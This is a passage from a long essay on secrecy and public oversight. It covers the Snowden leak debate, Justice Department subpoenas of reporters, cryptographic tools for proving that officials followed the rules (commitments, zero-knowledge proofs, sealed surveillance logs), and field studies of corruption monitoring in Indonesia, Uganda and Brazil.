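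Aftergood, writing in 2014, thought Snowden had met most, if not all, of Sagar's conditions, since many people considered the telephone programme an abuse. The appeals court ruled against the programme a month before Sagar's essay appeared. Sagar could answer that in 2013 Snowden had to go by the surveillance court's secret interpretation of the law. But if a secret ruling is enough to make a programme lawful when judging a leak, officials can prevent any leak about it from being justified by obtaining such a ruling. Delmas avoids this problem by asking whether the public ought to have known about the programme, whether or not it was legal.

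Sagar's second complaint, that Snowden disclosed far too much, is more persuasive. A debate about domestic telephone records did not require revealing how the NSA got into foreign computers. Delmas calls the manner of the leak "quite exemplary", because Snowden gave the files to journalists who edited them carefully. However, part of her evidence is praise from the editor of the *Guardian*, which published them. Outsiders also cannot easily measure the harm because, as Sagar says, the NSA has little reason to announce which plots it lost track of. The public therefore faces his dilemma again when it tries to judge the leak.

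He also objects that Snowden and the journalist Glenn Greenwald tried to avoid giving the government time to argue against publication. Snowden was furious when the *Washington Post* took legal advice first.

Snowden did not go up the chain of command before he leaked, but four NSA whistleblowers had already tried lawful channels. One of them, Thomas Drake, complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and the House and Senate intelligence committees. He later gave a newspaper documents that he said were unclassified. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before trial, and he pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence. Snowden had good reason to expect the same treatment or worse.

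Whether the leaks were justified depends on which documents one considers. The order for telephone records meets Delmas's conditions and, now that a court has ruled on the programme, probably Sagar's too. Many of the files on foreign spying do not meet Sagar's conditions, and it is doubtful that they meet Delmas's.

Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013. Aftergood finds his refusal to stand trial more troubling than his broken promise of secrecy, and quotes a federal judge, T. S. Ellis, who said that people who leak for good reasons must accept the consequences. That demand would be fairer if Snowden could defend his reasons in court, but the Espionage Act contains no public-interest defence, and Pozen reports that no court has accepted the argument that a document should not have been classified.

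### Leakers and reporters since 2025

Reporters who refuse to name their sources have depended heavily on the Justice Department's restraint. Its guidelines had treated subpoenas to journalists as a last resort since 1970, and in 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland banned most demands for their records. Congress never put this protection into law, so a new administration could drop it, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) pointed out.

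Attorney General Pam Bondi did so in April 2025. According to NPR's *Justice Department revokes Biden-era protections for reporters in leak investigations* (2025), prosecutors may again use subpoenas, court orders and search warrants to get information from journalists. Senior officials must approve each demand, the journalist must have advance notice, and the demand must be as narrow as possible. The department has since used these powers repeatedly:

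- In November 2025 it demanded the freelance reporter Matthew Cole's phone records from AT&T (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*). In February 2026 it subpoenaed his testimony and notes.
- In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of a *Washington Post* reporter and seized her devices. The department later subpoenaed reporters at the *Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, then withdrew the subpoenas (Richer and Tucker (2026), in *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*).
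- On 10 July 2026 it subpoenaed *New York Times* journalists, two days after the paper's first story about security concerns over the president's new plane (NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026)).

The department withdrew the *Times* subpoenas on 23 July, after Judge Arun Subramanian told its lawyers that a subpoena should be the last step in an investigation, not the first. *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026) reports that he would otherwise have rejected them. These retreats support Sagar's view that courts and newspapers constrain the government. But they came only after the government had begun to use the tools that Pozen said it was leaving unused. They also do little to reassure a potential source, who must decide whether to call a reporter before knowing if a judge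 will intervene.

Leakers still go to prison, whatever their reasons. Daniel Hale, who leaked documents about drone strikes that killed bystanders, was sentenced to 45 months in 2021. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who leaked Israel's plans for a strike on Iran, was sentenced to 37 months in 2025. In 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act to conspiring to obtain and disclose secrets, which weakened the assumption that only sources need to fear prosecution.

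Canada treats some leakers more leniently. Since 2001 an official bound to secrecy has had a defence if he revealed a crime by someone in government and the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. He must normally have told his department and a review body first, so the defence would probably have failed for Snowden. Sweden protects sources' anonymity. Its officials may give the press much confidential information for publication, and public authorities generally may not try to identify them. This protection does not cover the gravest security secrets or handing over a secret document, so an official can tip off a reporter more safely than he can supply documents to prove the claim.

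### When fewer people can tell

All these protections assume that somebody inside knows about the wrongdoing and minds. Suppose each person who knows of an abuse has a 1% chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that at least one of them tells is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 95% with 300 people, 26% with 30, and 3% with three. A tax office that wants to harass the government's critics with audits might once have needed hundreds of clerks to pick out the names and open the files. If software chooses whom to audit, perhaps three engineers know about the instruction, and the inspectors who carry out the audits see an ordinary list.

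In practice, insiders' decisions to leak are not independent. An agency that hires for loyalty may keep 300 people quiet, while one brave colleague can encourage others. Technology has made copying easier for the remaining insiders. Ellsberg had to photocopy his 7,000 pages, whereas Snowden could copy a huge number of files electronically. But computers can also record who opened each file, and if only three engineers knew a secret, investigators have only three suspects. Each engineer therefore has more reason to stay silent than a clerk among hundreds. If the chance that any one of them tells falls to 0.1%, the chance that the public hears from at least one is 0.3%.

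Insiders can also stop an abuse by refusing to take part. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials and the director of the FBI prepared to resign over part of President Bush's warrantless surveillance programme, and he agreed to change it. They told no reporter, but Bush needed their cooperation and feared the scandal their resignations would cause. A government that automates its enforcement needs less cooperation from junior staff, such as the clerks who would otherwise open audits. A legislature could require officials from several agencies to review and approve the software's instructions, so that more people could expose an abuse or refuse to take part in it. This would cost money and slow the work, and the government would have to accept more potential witnesses.

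## Proving good conduct without revealing the details

A citizen may need to know only one thing about a secret to judge it, whereas Sagar's dilemma assumes that she has to see the secret itself, and that it is useless once everyone has seen it. For example, a sniffer dog can show that a suitcase contains no explosives without anyone opening it, and a secret ballot shows who won an election without revealing how anyone voted. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses both examples to illustrate structured transparency, which means deciding in advance who may learn what from secret information, and then making it hard for anyone to learn more. If this can be done, the choice between disclosure and secrecy is partly false, because an official could prove that he obeyed a rule and keep everything else secret.

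### Separating one fact from the rest

It is usually hard to share one fact without revealing others, which Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. A barman only needs to know that a customer is old enough to drink, but her driving licence also shows her name and address. She can't just cut out the date of birth, because it proves nothing once separated from the licence. After the barman has read her address, she also can't stop him from passing it on, which they call the copy problem. She could instead show the licence to someone they both trust, but then somebody has to watch that person, as with any proxy overseer.

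A complete solution has up to five parts, and a yearly count of police wiretaps would need all of them:

| Guarantee | What it means | In the count of wiretaps |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People who process the information cannot read it | Whoever adds up the figures cannot see any one judge's figure |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the information | No town with a single judge gets its own total |
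| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | Each figure comes from a real judge |
| Output verification | The processing is correct | The total really is the sum of the figures |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | The police cannot quietly add a breakdown by name |

Output privacy is easy to overlook. If a court office publishes one total for a state and another for the state without Green County, anyone can subtract to get Green County's figure. Differential privacy adds a small random error to each published number, which strictly limits what people can infer about any single case.

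### Sealed records that nobody can alter

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that its owner leaves in public view. It can be built from a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. One common formula, SHA-256, always gives 256 binary digits, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different result. To seal an order, a judge adds a long random number r to its text m and publishes

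c = SHA-256(m, r)

Nobody has a practical way to work back from c to the order. When the judge later publishes m and r, anyone can run the formula and check that the result is c. She cannot substitute a different order, because no known method could find another text that produces c in a reasonable time. The random number prevents guessing. If a judge sealed a suspect's email address without it, a gang could run the formula on its own members' addresses and look for a match.

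The judge posts c to an append-only log, a public list that people can add to but not edit. One way to build such a log is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the one before. Altering an entry from March would change every later fingerprint, and anyone who had kept a copy of yesterday's fingerprint would notice. Browsers such as Chrome already use public logs to check on the companies that issue security certificates to websites. In 2015 Google found from these logs that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Google could recognise its own name in the logs, which nobody can do when the entries are sealed.

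### Checking a bomb without seeing inside it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. One clear example, cited by Trask and colleagues, is a 2014 proposal by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston for checking nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty. An inspector must confirm that a country is dismantling a real warhead, not a dummy, but the country will not let him learn how its warheads are built.

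The inspector first picks a warhead from a deployed missile to serve as a template, because a deployed warhead is almost certainly real. Technicians then fire neutrons through the template and through the object he is checking, and detectors behind each one count the neutrons that get through. The raw counts would reveal the design, so the host country secretly starts each detector at a number that a real warhead would bring up to about 1,000. If a real warhead lets about 300 neutrons through at one spot, the host starts the detectors there at 700. A dummy that let 500 through at that spot would bring its detector to 1,200.

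The host could try to cheat by starting the dummy's detector at 500. To prevent this, the inspector has the host prepare two sealed sets of detectors, then tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind which object. If the sets differ, the host has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, so its chance of passing ten rounds is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An honest host passes every time, and the inspector learns nothing about the design because he could have predicted before the test that every reading would be about 1,000.

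In a 2016 laboratory experiment, Glaser, Goldston and other researchers showed that the method could tell whether two arrangements of metal cubes matched. A match shows only that two objects are alike, so a dummy would pass the test if the template were also a dummy.

Computers can make similar proofs about sealed records, as short files that anyone can check later. In one common method, software translates a claim, such as "these two envelopes contain the same email address", into a long list of equations and combines them into a single equation between two polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if there are about 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false claim will almost certainly fail at a point chosen at random. A public "proving key" contains the chosen point in scrambled form, so people can calculate with it without learning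 it. Anyone who knew the point could construct a false proof that works there, so whoever creates the key has to destroy the unscrambled point.

### Adding up figures that nobody shares

Secure multiparty computation lets people calculate a joint result from figures they keep private. For example, three judges who issued 5, 8 and 2 orders can find the total without telling anyone their own number. Each judge splits her number into three random-looking shares and sends one to each of three servers. The last three digits of the shares' sum give her number.

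| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum (last three digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 5 orders | 412 | 733 | 860 | 005 |
| Judge with 8 orders | 150 | 291 | 567 | 008 |
| Judge with 2 orders | 904 | 038 | 060 | 002 |
| Server's total | 466 | 062 | 487 | 015 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the result, and the three results give the total of 15. Two servers that pooled their data could not work out any judge's number, but all three could.

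### A public log of secret orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) combines these tools to make secret surveillance orders checkable. In 2016 American law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts. Many such requests rest on a sealed court order, and the company is often forbidden to tell the customer. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal these orders. Hardly anyone appeals them, because the target doesn't know about the order, the company saves money by complying, and an agency whose request is denied would rather not risk a precedent that makes surveillance harder. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

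The 2018 design goes further. A search of one email account would work like this:

1. The judge signs the order, posts a commitment to it in the public log and states when the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the email company. It posts a commitment to the request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the account it named is the one in the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's digital signature and the agency's entry, then hands over the data. It posts a commitment to what it supplied and a proof that this matches the order.
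4. Every few months, judges split their figures into twelve shares, one for each of twelve regional appeals courts, which jointly compute national totals.
5. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and can check that she has produced the original order.

In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested for forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year. Under this design, the company would have checked for a digital signature, which she could not have forged by hand. The log also helps when judges forget to lift a seal, since it lists the date on which each seal should end.

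Even a sealed entry can reveal that a local judge approved some surveillance, and in a quiet district that alone might lead a gang to change its habits. A judge could therefore sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts, and an agency could prove that its request matched one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one.

Frankle and colleagues built a prototype and measured its costs:

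| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Create a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Store a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Check that a request matches a particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Check that it matches one of 1,000 orders | Up to 338 milliseconds |
| Add up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

Calculating answers to threshold questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google's data, was much slower and could take tens of minutes. That would still be acceptable for a twice-yearly report. The tests ran on a single computer with made-up figures, and the time for adding up the totals excludes sending the shares to the appeals courts. The tests show that the calculations are practical, but not that 900 judges and their staff would use the system correctly.

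Zero-knowledge proofs have since reached ordinary consumers. In 2025 Google began adding them to its Wallet app, so that people could prove they were over a certain age without revealing their date of birth. This lets businesses such as bars check citizens, but it is harder for citizens to check an official this way because the official has to agree to it.

### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

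The same methods can check decisions that officials make by computer. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) discusses software that selects taxpayers for audit, grants visas and decides which neighbourhoods the police watch. Kroll and colleagues want to prove what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an agency fixed its rules in advance and applied them consistently.

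A tax office could prove that it chooses whom to audit by a fixed formula without publishing the formula, which would help people evade it. Before the year begins, the office posts a cryptographic commitment to the formula, which fixes the formula without revealing it. For each taxpayer, it then posts a commitment to her data and the decision, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed formula gives this decision for these data. A taxpayer can check the proof and ask the office to open the commitment to her own data, in case it has her income wrong. If an official adds a critic of the government whom the formula did not select, he cannot produce a valid proof for her.

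Some audits select people at random, and an official could keep drawing names until he got the ones he wanted. The office can prevent this by committing to a secret number and combining it with the result of a public lottery held afterwards, so that neither the number nor the lottery result alone determines who is chosen.

The sealed formula may be unfair. If it raised the score of everyone who had donated to the opposition, each audit of a donor would still come with a valid proof. In a short summary of their work, *accountable algorithms* (2016), Kroll and his co-authors recommend that policymakers think in terms of invariants, facts about a system that hold whatever its inputs. Policymakers could require the office to prove, for example, that changing a taxpayer's donations would never change her score.

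Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that such techniques cannot rule out bias, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. An audit formula that ignores donations might still pick out shops that take cash, and most of their owners might belong to one minority. Someone could detect this bias only by comparing who was audited with who had cheated. A proof of consistency would still be useful, because it would stop an official from adding names by hand.

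### Missing records and bad rules

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can ensure that a log matches what happened. An agency might send a company a request and post nothing to the log. The company would see that the entry was missing and could tell a judge, but if it was colluding with the agency, outsiders would see nothing wrong. Bentham's registers were open to the same kind of collusion.

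The designers' answer is to have a judge check the log when prosecutors use the data at trial. This could deter police who want a conviction. It would not deter an official who wants to blackmail someone, and it would do little to restrain intelligence agencies, whose files may never reach a courtroom. Inspectors would still have to visit the agencies and look for unlogged searches.

A proof that surveillance complied with a court order also assumes that the order was properly obtained. The FBI could have proved that its surveillance of Carter Page matched four court orders even though it had left facts out of its applications, because no cryptographic commitment would have covered those facts.

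Goldwasser and Park had earlier proposed, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, using cryptography where the law itself is secret. Applied to the bulk collection of telephone records, their approach might have let the NSA prove that it was obeying the surveillance court. Even a valid proof would have falsely reassured people who didn't know about the court's secret interpretation of "relevant". It would have been much more useful to require the agency to prove how many people's records each order covered, because that would have exposed the court's interpretation at once without naming any suspects.

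The choice of which facts an agency must prove matters as much as the mathematics of the proof. An agency might willingly prove that all its searches had orders but decline to count how many of the targets were journalists. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and ask for whom an ideal flow of information is ideal. One safeguard is second-order publicity, in which the legislature openly debates which facts an agency has to prove. But legislators can ask only about abuses they have thought of, so deep secrets would mostly remain hidden.

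### Trusting the mathematics

Few people can follow a zero-knowledge proof, so most would have to rely on experts. Trask and colleagues think these tools can solve the problem of who watches the watchers, because small organisations could audit information they are not allowed to see. They are partly right, since even the government's fiercest critics could check a proof on their own computers, while a cleared inspector's report is hard to check because the evidence is classified. But the experts all rely on some of the same mathematical assumptions, which can be wrong.

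In September 2026, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption, which protects messages and web browsing. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but did not name the affected methods or explain how they had found the weaknesses.

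Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the agency's list of methods to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These curves underlie many digital signatures and much encryption. The list also includes pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about this size. This matters here because the proofs in the 2018 prototype are pairing-based. If Valsorda is right, the parts of that design would fare differently:

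| Part of the design | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 commitments | Nothing new, since the NSA's list names no hash function |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Recover the secret point from the proving key and "prove" false claims |
| Digital signatures, if they use these curves | Post entries in a judge's name |
| Shares sent to the appeals courts, if these curves protect them | Decrypt all twelve and learn a judge's figure |

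An attacker who broke the curves could forge new proofs. A corrupt agency with this ability could search any account and post a valid-looking proof that a judge had approved the search. Old proofs still wouldn't reveal whose email the police had read, because they hide this information perfectly, even from someone with unlimited computing power. The warhead test would be unaffected, because it relies on counting neutrons.

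The findings do not make such proofs impossible. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which cover encryption and signatures. Some proof systems also rely on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, though their proofs are far larger than 287 bytes. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, denies that the foundations of cryptography are crumbling and argues that attempts to break it make it stronger. She has an interest here, since she helped design the sealed-orders system and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But the statements from NIST and the two AI companies support her on the newer standards.

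Old entries are a harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses have always existed, so somebody may have found them years ago. A proof from 2020 may therefore be dishonest even if the public learned of the flaw only in 2026. An agency could prove its old claims again with a safer method if it had kept its orders and random numbers. If it had destroyed them, outsiders could not tell whether it had been careless or had something to hide.

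## Does anyone watch what officials disclose?

Even if a tax office posted a valid proof with every audit, and any critic could check it at home, perhaps nobody would. Bentham's Public Opinion Tribunal has the same weakness, because it can punish an official only if some of its members look at what he did. Critics argue that most people have good reason not to look.

### One citizen's costs and gains

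The American economist Anthony Downs gave the standard version of this argument in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In a passage that the blogger DBx (2017) quotes, Downs writes that one person's vote "is lost in a sea of other votes". A voter benefits when the others are well informed, however little she knows, and her own knowledge can't make up for it when they are badly informed. She therefore gains almost nothing by studying politics, and every other voter can reason the same way. Staying uninformed because learning takes more effort than it is worth is called rational ignorance. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes Downs's conclusion that for many citizens, rational behaviour "excludes any investment whatever in political information".

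Suppose officials in a city of 100,000 people steal 1 million dollars a year from the road budget, or 10 dollars per resident. A resident who values her time at 20 dollars an hour could read the published accounts in ten hours. Reading them would give her a one in 1,000 chance of ending the theft for a year.

| | Expected gain | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| For her | 10 × 0.001 = 1 cent | 200 dollars |
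| For the whole city | 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 dollars | 200 dollars |

The city would gain five times the 200 dollars that the reader's work costs, but she would lose almost all of that money. A reader who finds a fraud can tell a newspaper, so she may have more influence than a single voter. But even if she were certain to succeed, she would be spending 200 dollars to save 10.

Other people have more to gain. A contractor who lost the paving work to an official's cousin might make 50,000 dollars if the fraud came out, so even a 1% chance of exposing it is worth 500 dollars to him. A reporter earns a salary for reading accounts, and a few residents will read them out of anger or curiosity. Bentham needed only a few such readers, since he expected most of the tribunal to adopt the opinion of a small committee. Downs's argument is therefore a weaker objection to Bentham than to anyone who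 hopes for a well-informed electorate. But many committee members will have something to gain, and the contractor would be just as eager to smear an honest official who chose a cheaper bid.

*When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* is more pessimistic, arguing that information shortcuts such as party labels do not overcome voters' ignorance and sometimes make it worse. It also argues that the modern state does so much that even knowledgeable voters often cannot keep track of it.

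### Patrols and alarms

The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied to a similar complaint that the US Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise government agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of agencies' actions for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups find violations, complain about them and seek a remedy.

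A legislator has good reason to prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, she may spend weeks reviewing a sample of decisions that harmed none of her voters and still miss the ones that did. With an alarm, she hears from someone with a grievance, who will be grateful if she fixes it. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) also notes that alarms attract headlines, while routine monitoring brings little political reward. On this view, Congress may supervise agencies quite well even if it rarely patrols, and the same may be true of a public that ignores most official records.

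An alarm works only under three conditions:

1. The victim knows about the harm. The residents in the example each lose 10 dollars a year to road fraud and probably never notice.
2. She can complain safely and at a reasonable cost. A migrant who fears deportation will not report the officer who took his wages.
3. Someone with power believes her. A prisoner may have only his word against that of three guards.

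The second condition involves a trade-off. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) showed in *Learning from Oversight* that what Congress learns depends partly on how hard it is to complain. If complaining takes no effort, Congress may overlook serious cases among trivial ones, but if it requires a lawyer, Congress will hear mainly from industries that employ lawyers.

Alarms also miss abuses that please everyone directly involved, such as a bribe to escape a fair fine. Because alarms depend on complaints, officials can focus on avoiding complaints instead of doing their jobs well. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, warns that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. A police officer can avoid nearly all complaints by stopping nobody, since a burglar's next victim won't know to complain that an officer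 chose to let the burglar pass.

### Villagers and auditors

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared inspection by higher authorities with monitoring by the people affected, in an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Officials could steal by charging for rocks they never bought or by billing for work villagers had done unpaid.

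To measure the theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. He also had four short test roads built to find out how much material is normally lost without any theft. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

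Before work began, Olken told officials in randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. The usual chance was about 4%. Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages without this warning and 19.2% in villages with it. Most of his other calculations gave similar results, though in one the fall was under five percentage points and could have been due to chance.

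Officials could be sure of an audit and still escape punishment. The auditors found faults in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and hardly any would have supported a prosecution. The auditors also did not check who got the jobs, and officials adapted. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

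Olken separately tested monitoring by villagers. Officials had to explain their spending at public meetings, but Javanese villagers think it rude to attend without an invitation, so the village head could fill the room with his supporters. In randomly chosen villages, Olken distributed 300 or 500 extra invitations before each meeting. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

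The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no measurable effect on missing materials, which made up much more of the cost. Olken found signs that villagers knew more about the missing materials than about the missing wages. But the result is what we would expect from Downs's argument, because a labourer who exposed a false wage bill might get his own money back, whereas a thin layer of gravel harmed everyone a little.

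Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, which a member of Olken's team summarised at the meeting. Missing spending fell by five to nine percentage points where schoolchildren took the forms home, but did not fall where neighbourhood heads handed them out. The heads apparently favoured their friends, since the comments they collected were kinder even though more money was missing. Olken thinks the forms worked more by showing villagers that many others shared their doubts, and so would support someone who challenged the officials, than by revealing new problems.

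Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed his data and came to a more favourable view of the villagers. They estimate that invitations and comment forms together reduced missing spending by 8 to 10 percentage points where no audit was certain, and by almost nothing where one was. The averages for villages where schools distributed the invitations show the pattern:

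| Missing spending | Usual 4% chance of audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

By these figures, each kind of watching worked on its own, but adding the second had no further effect. In villages expecting auditors, people attended fewer meetings, spoke less and raised fewer problems. Gonzalez and his co-authors suggest that villagers saw little point in making the effort when professionals were coming anyway. If so, better official oversight can give people a sensible reason to stay less informed. But the researchers found this pattern by dividing an existing experiment into small groups, which makes a chance result more likely, so it needs a new test.

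### Knowing what is owed

Unlike the villagers, who could at least see the road, many people in Uganda did not know that officials owed them anything. The central government gave each primary school a grant for supplies, based on its number of pupils, and sent the money through district officials. In 1995 the average school received 24% of its entitlement, and more than half of schools received nothing. According to Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, parents and teachers mostly did not know the grant existed, so nobody could complain that money was missing.

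At the end of 1997 the government began publishing its monthly transfers to each district in the national newspapers. Reinikka and Svensson (2005) report in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* that by 2001 the average school received 82% of its grant. They compared schools by their distance from the nearest newspaper outlet. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the size and timing of the grant, and the share of the grant that reached their schools rose more. According to Hubbard, schools with newspapers had not improved faster than others before the campaign, so these schools are unlikely to have simply been better run.

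The case became famous as proof that publishing a few figures could almost end corruption. Hubbard objects that much else changed at the same time:

- The government had paid districts a single lump sum for 24 purposes. It now paid the school grant into a separate account.
- It abolished school fees, so parents heard a great deal about who was supposed to pay for schools.
- Foreign donors made aid conditional on the money reaching schools, and the education ministry audited the flow of funds.

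Reinikka and Svensson once suggested that the information campaign explained nearly 75% of the improvement. Hubbard reports that they dropped this figure from later versions, and that Svensson told him they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it. Schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 percentage points more than schools without. Since the average rise was 58 points, schools without newspapers must have gained at least 44. Some of that gain may still have come from the campaign, because teachers talk and a district official could not be sure which schools had read the figures.

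The share of the grant that officials took fell far more than the amount. Hubbard estimates that they diverted about 6 billion of 8 billion shillings in 1995 and 7 billion of 39 billion in 2001. After inflation, the amount fell by only 12%. He accepts that they would probably have stolen much more of the larger grant without the new safeguards.

Kuecken and Valfort (2015), in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, repeated the analysis and confirmed that the campaign reduced theft. They also found that it raised enrolment, but only when they used a more accurate count of pupils. They could not support the original claim that pupils learned more.

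Research on Ugandan health clinics better isolates the value of specific information. The score cards that preceded a large fall in child deaths came with meetings between residents and staff, so the meetings alone might have caused the fall. In a second experiment, reported in *Information is Power*, Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson encouraged residents to take part without giving them figures on staff performance, and neither care nor health improved. Residents needed a standard for judging the clinic, just as head teachers needed to know the size of the grant.

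### Lotteries and cameras

Information helps only if someone can act on it, so it matters what officials fear when they expect exposure. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* reports a research sample of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Because the choice was random, researchers could compare municipalities that auditors had already visited with similar ones they had not.

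Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit of a Brazilian town reduced later corruption there by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is only the extra effect of having been audited before. Every mayor knew that the lottery might pick his town, and the figure leaves out any restraint this put on all mayors at once. It therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the larger fall in Indonesia, which was 8.5 percentage points, or about 30% of the original level.

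Earlier research on these audits focused on whether voters punished the mayors whom auditors exposed. Avis and colleagues instead attribute most of the reduction to consequences other than losing an election, mainly the threat of legal action. They couldn't measure this directly from the lottery, because the same audit informs both voters and prosecutors. They separated the two effects with a mathematical model of how politicians weigh their risks, so the size of each effect is less certain than the overall 8% reduction.

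Police body cameras are a purer test of the effect of being observable, since they record an officer's conduct without adding a new inspector. Bentham's inspection principle suggests that officers who might be watched at any moment will behave as if they always were. According to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, a 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, seemed to confirm this. David Yokum and Anita Ravishankar later led a much larger trial in Washington, DC, with 2,224 officers. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) reports that officers with cameras used force and drew complaints about as often as those without.

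The trial may have found little effect because supervisors seldom watched the recordings, or seldom punished what they saw. Washington's officers may already have been fairly careful, leaving less to improve than in other cities. Officers without cameras also worked alongside colleagues who had them, which could have made the two groups behave alike. The trial does not show which explanation is right, but it is good evidence that recording officials does not by itself do much to restrain them. Cameras may still help a court decide what happened in a particular case.

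### How many acts to check

An overseer who can't watch everything can check a random sample. If a share f of official acts is abusive and she checks n of them, the chance that her sample contains at least one abusive act is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose customs officers search 100,000 travellers a year and 1% of the searches are abusive. An auditor who checks 300 searches at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one abusive search. She would need about as many checks if there were 10 million searches, which helps anyone supervising software that makes millions of decisions.

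Rarer abuses take larger samples to detect. If only one search in 1,000 is abusive, an inspector who checks 300 has a 26% chance of finding at least one, and she would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The formula assumes that she recognises every abusive search she checks. If she recognises only half of them, the share she can detect in the first example falls from 1% to 0.5%, and her chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 78%. The sample also excludes any searches that officers didn't record.

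Checking a sample is better for revealing a widespread practice than for deterring a single act. She would expect to find three of the 1,000 abusive searches. An officer who abuses one traveller runs a 0.3% risk that she will check that search, which is unlikely to worry him. But if officers carried out all 1,000 under a secret order to harass one religious group, any of the three could lead her to the order.

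To deter individuals, overseers have to check more often or punish more heavily. Olken's audits cost about 335 dollars per village and reduced theft by about 468 dollars, so they paid for themselves even with every village audited. He suggests that auditing fewer villages might be better value, because halving the audits would halve the cost but might preserve most of the deterrence.

### Shame or prosecution

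These studies do not support the hope that disclosure will lead most citizens to monitor officials. People did so effectively when they had wages or a school grant to recover, or when the government paid them. They also needed a way to make someone act on what they found. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, which describes another field experiment in Uganda, suggests that citizen monitoring often fails because the findings never reach officials with the authority to punish.

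It is less clear whether the public has to hear the findings too. In Java the auditors reported to the government and read their results aloud at a village meeting, so a corrupt official had to fear both his superiors and his neighbours. Olken's estimates suggest that the neighbours mattered. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, knowing that an audit was certain cut missing spending to about 6%. The Brazilian model suggests that the courts mattered more.

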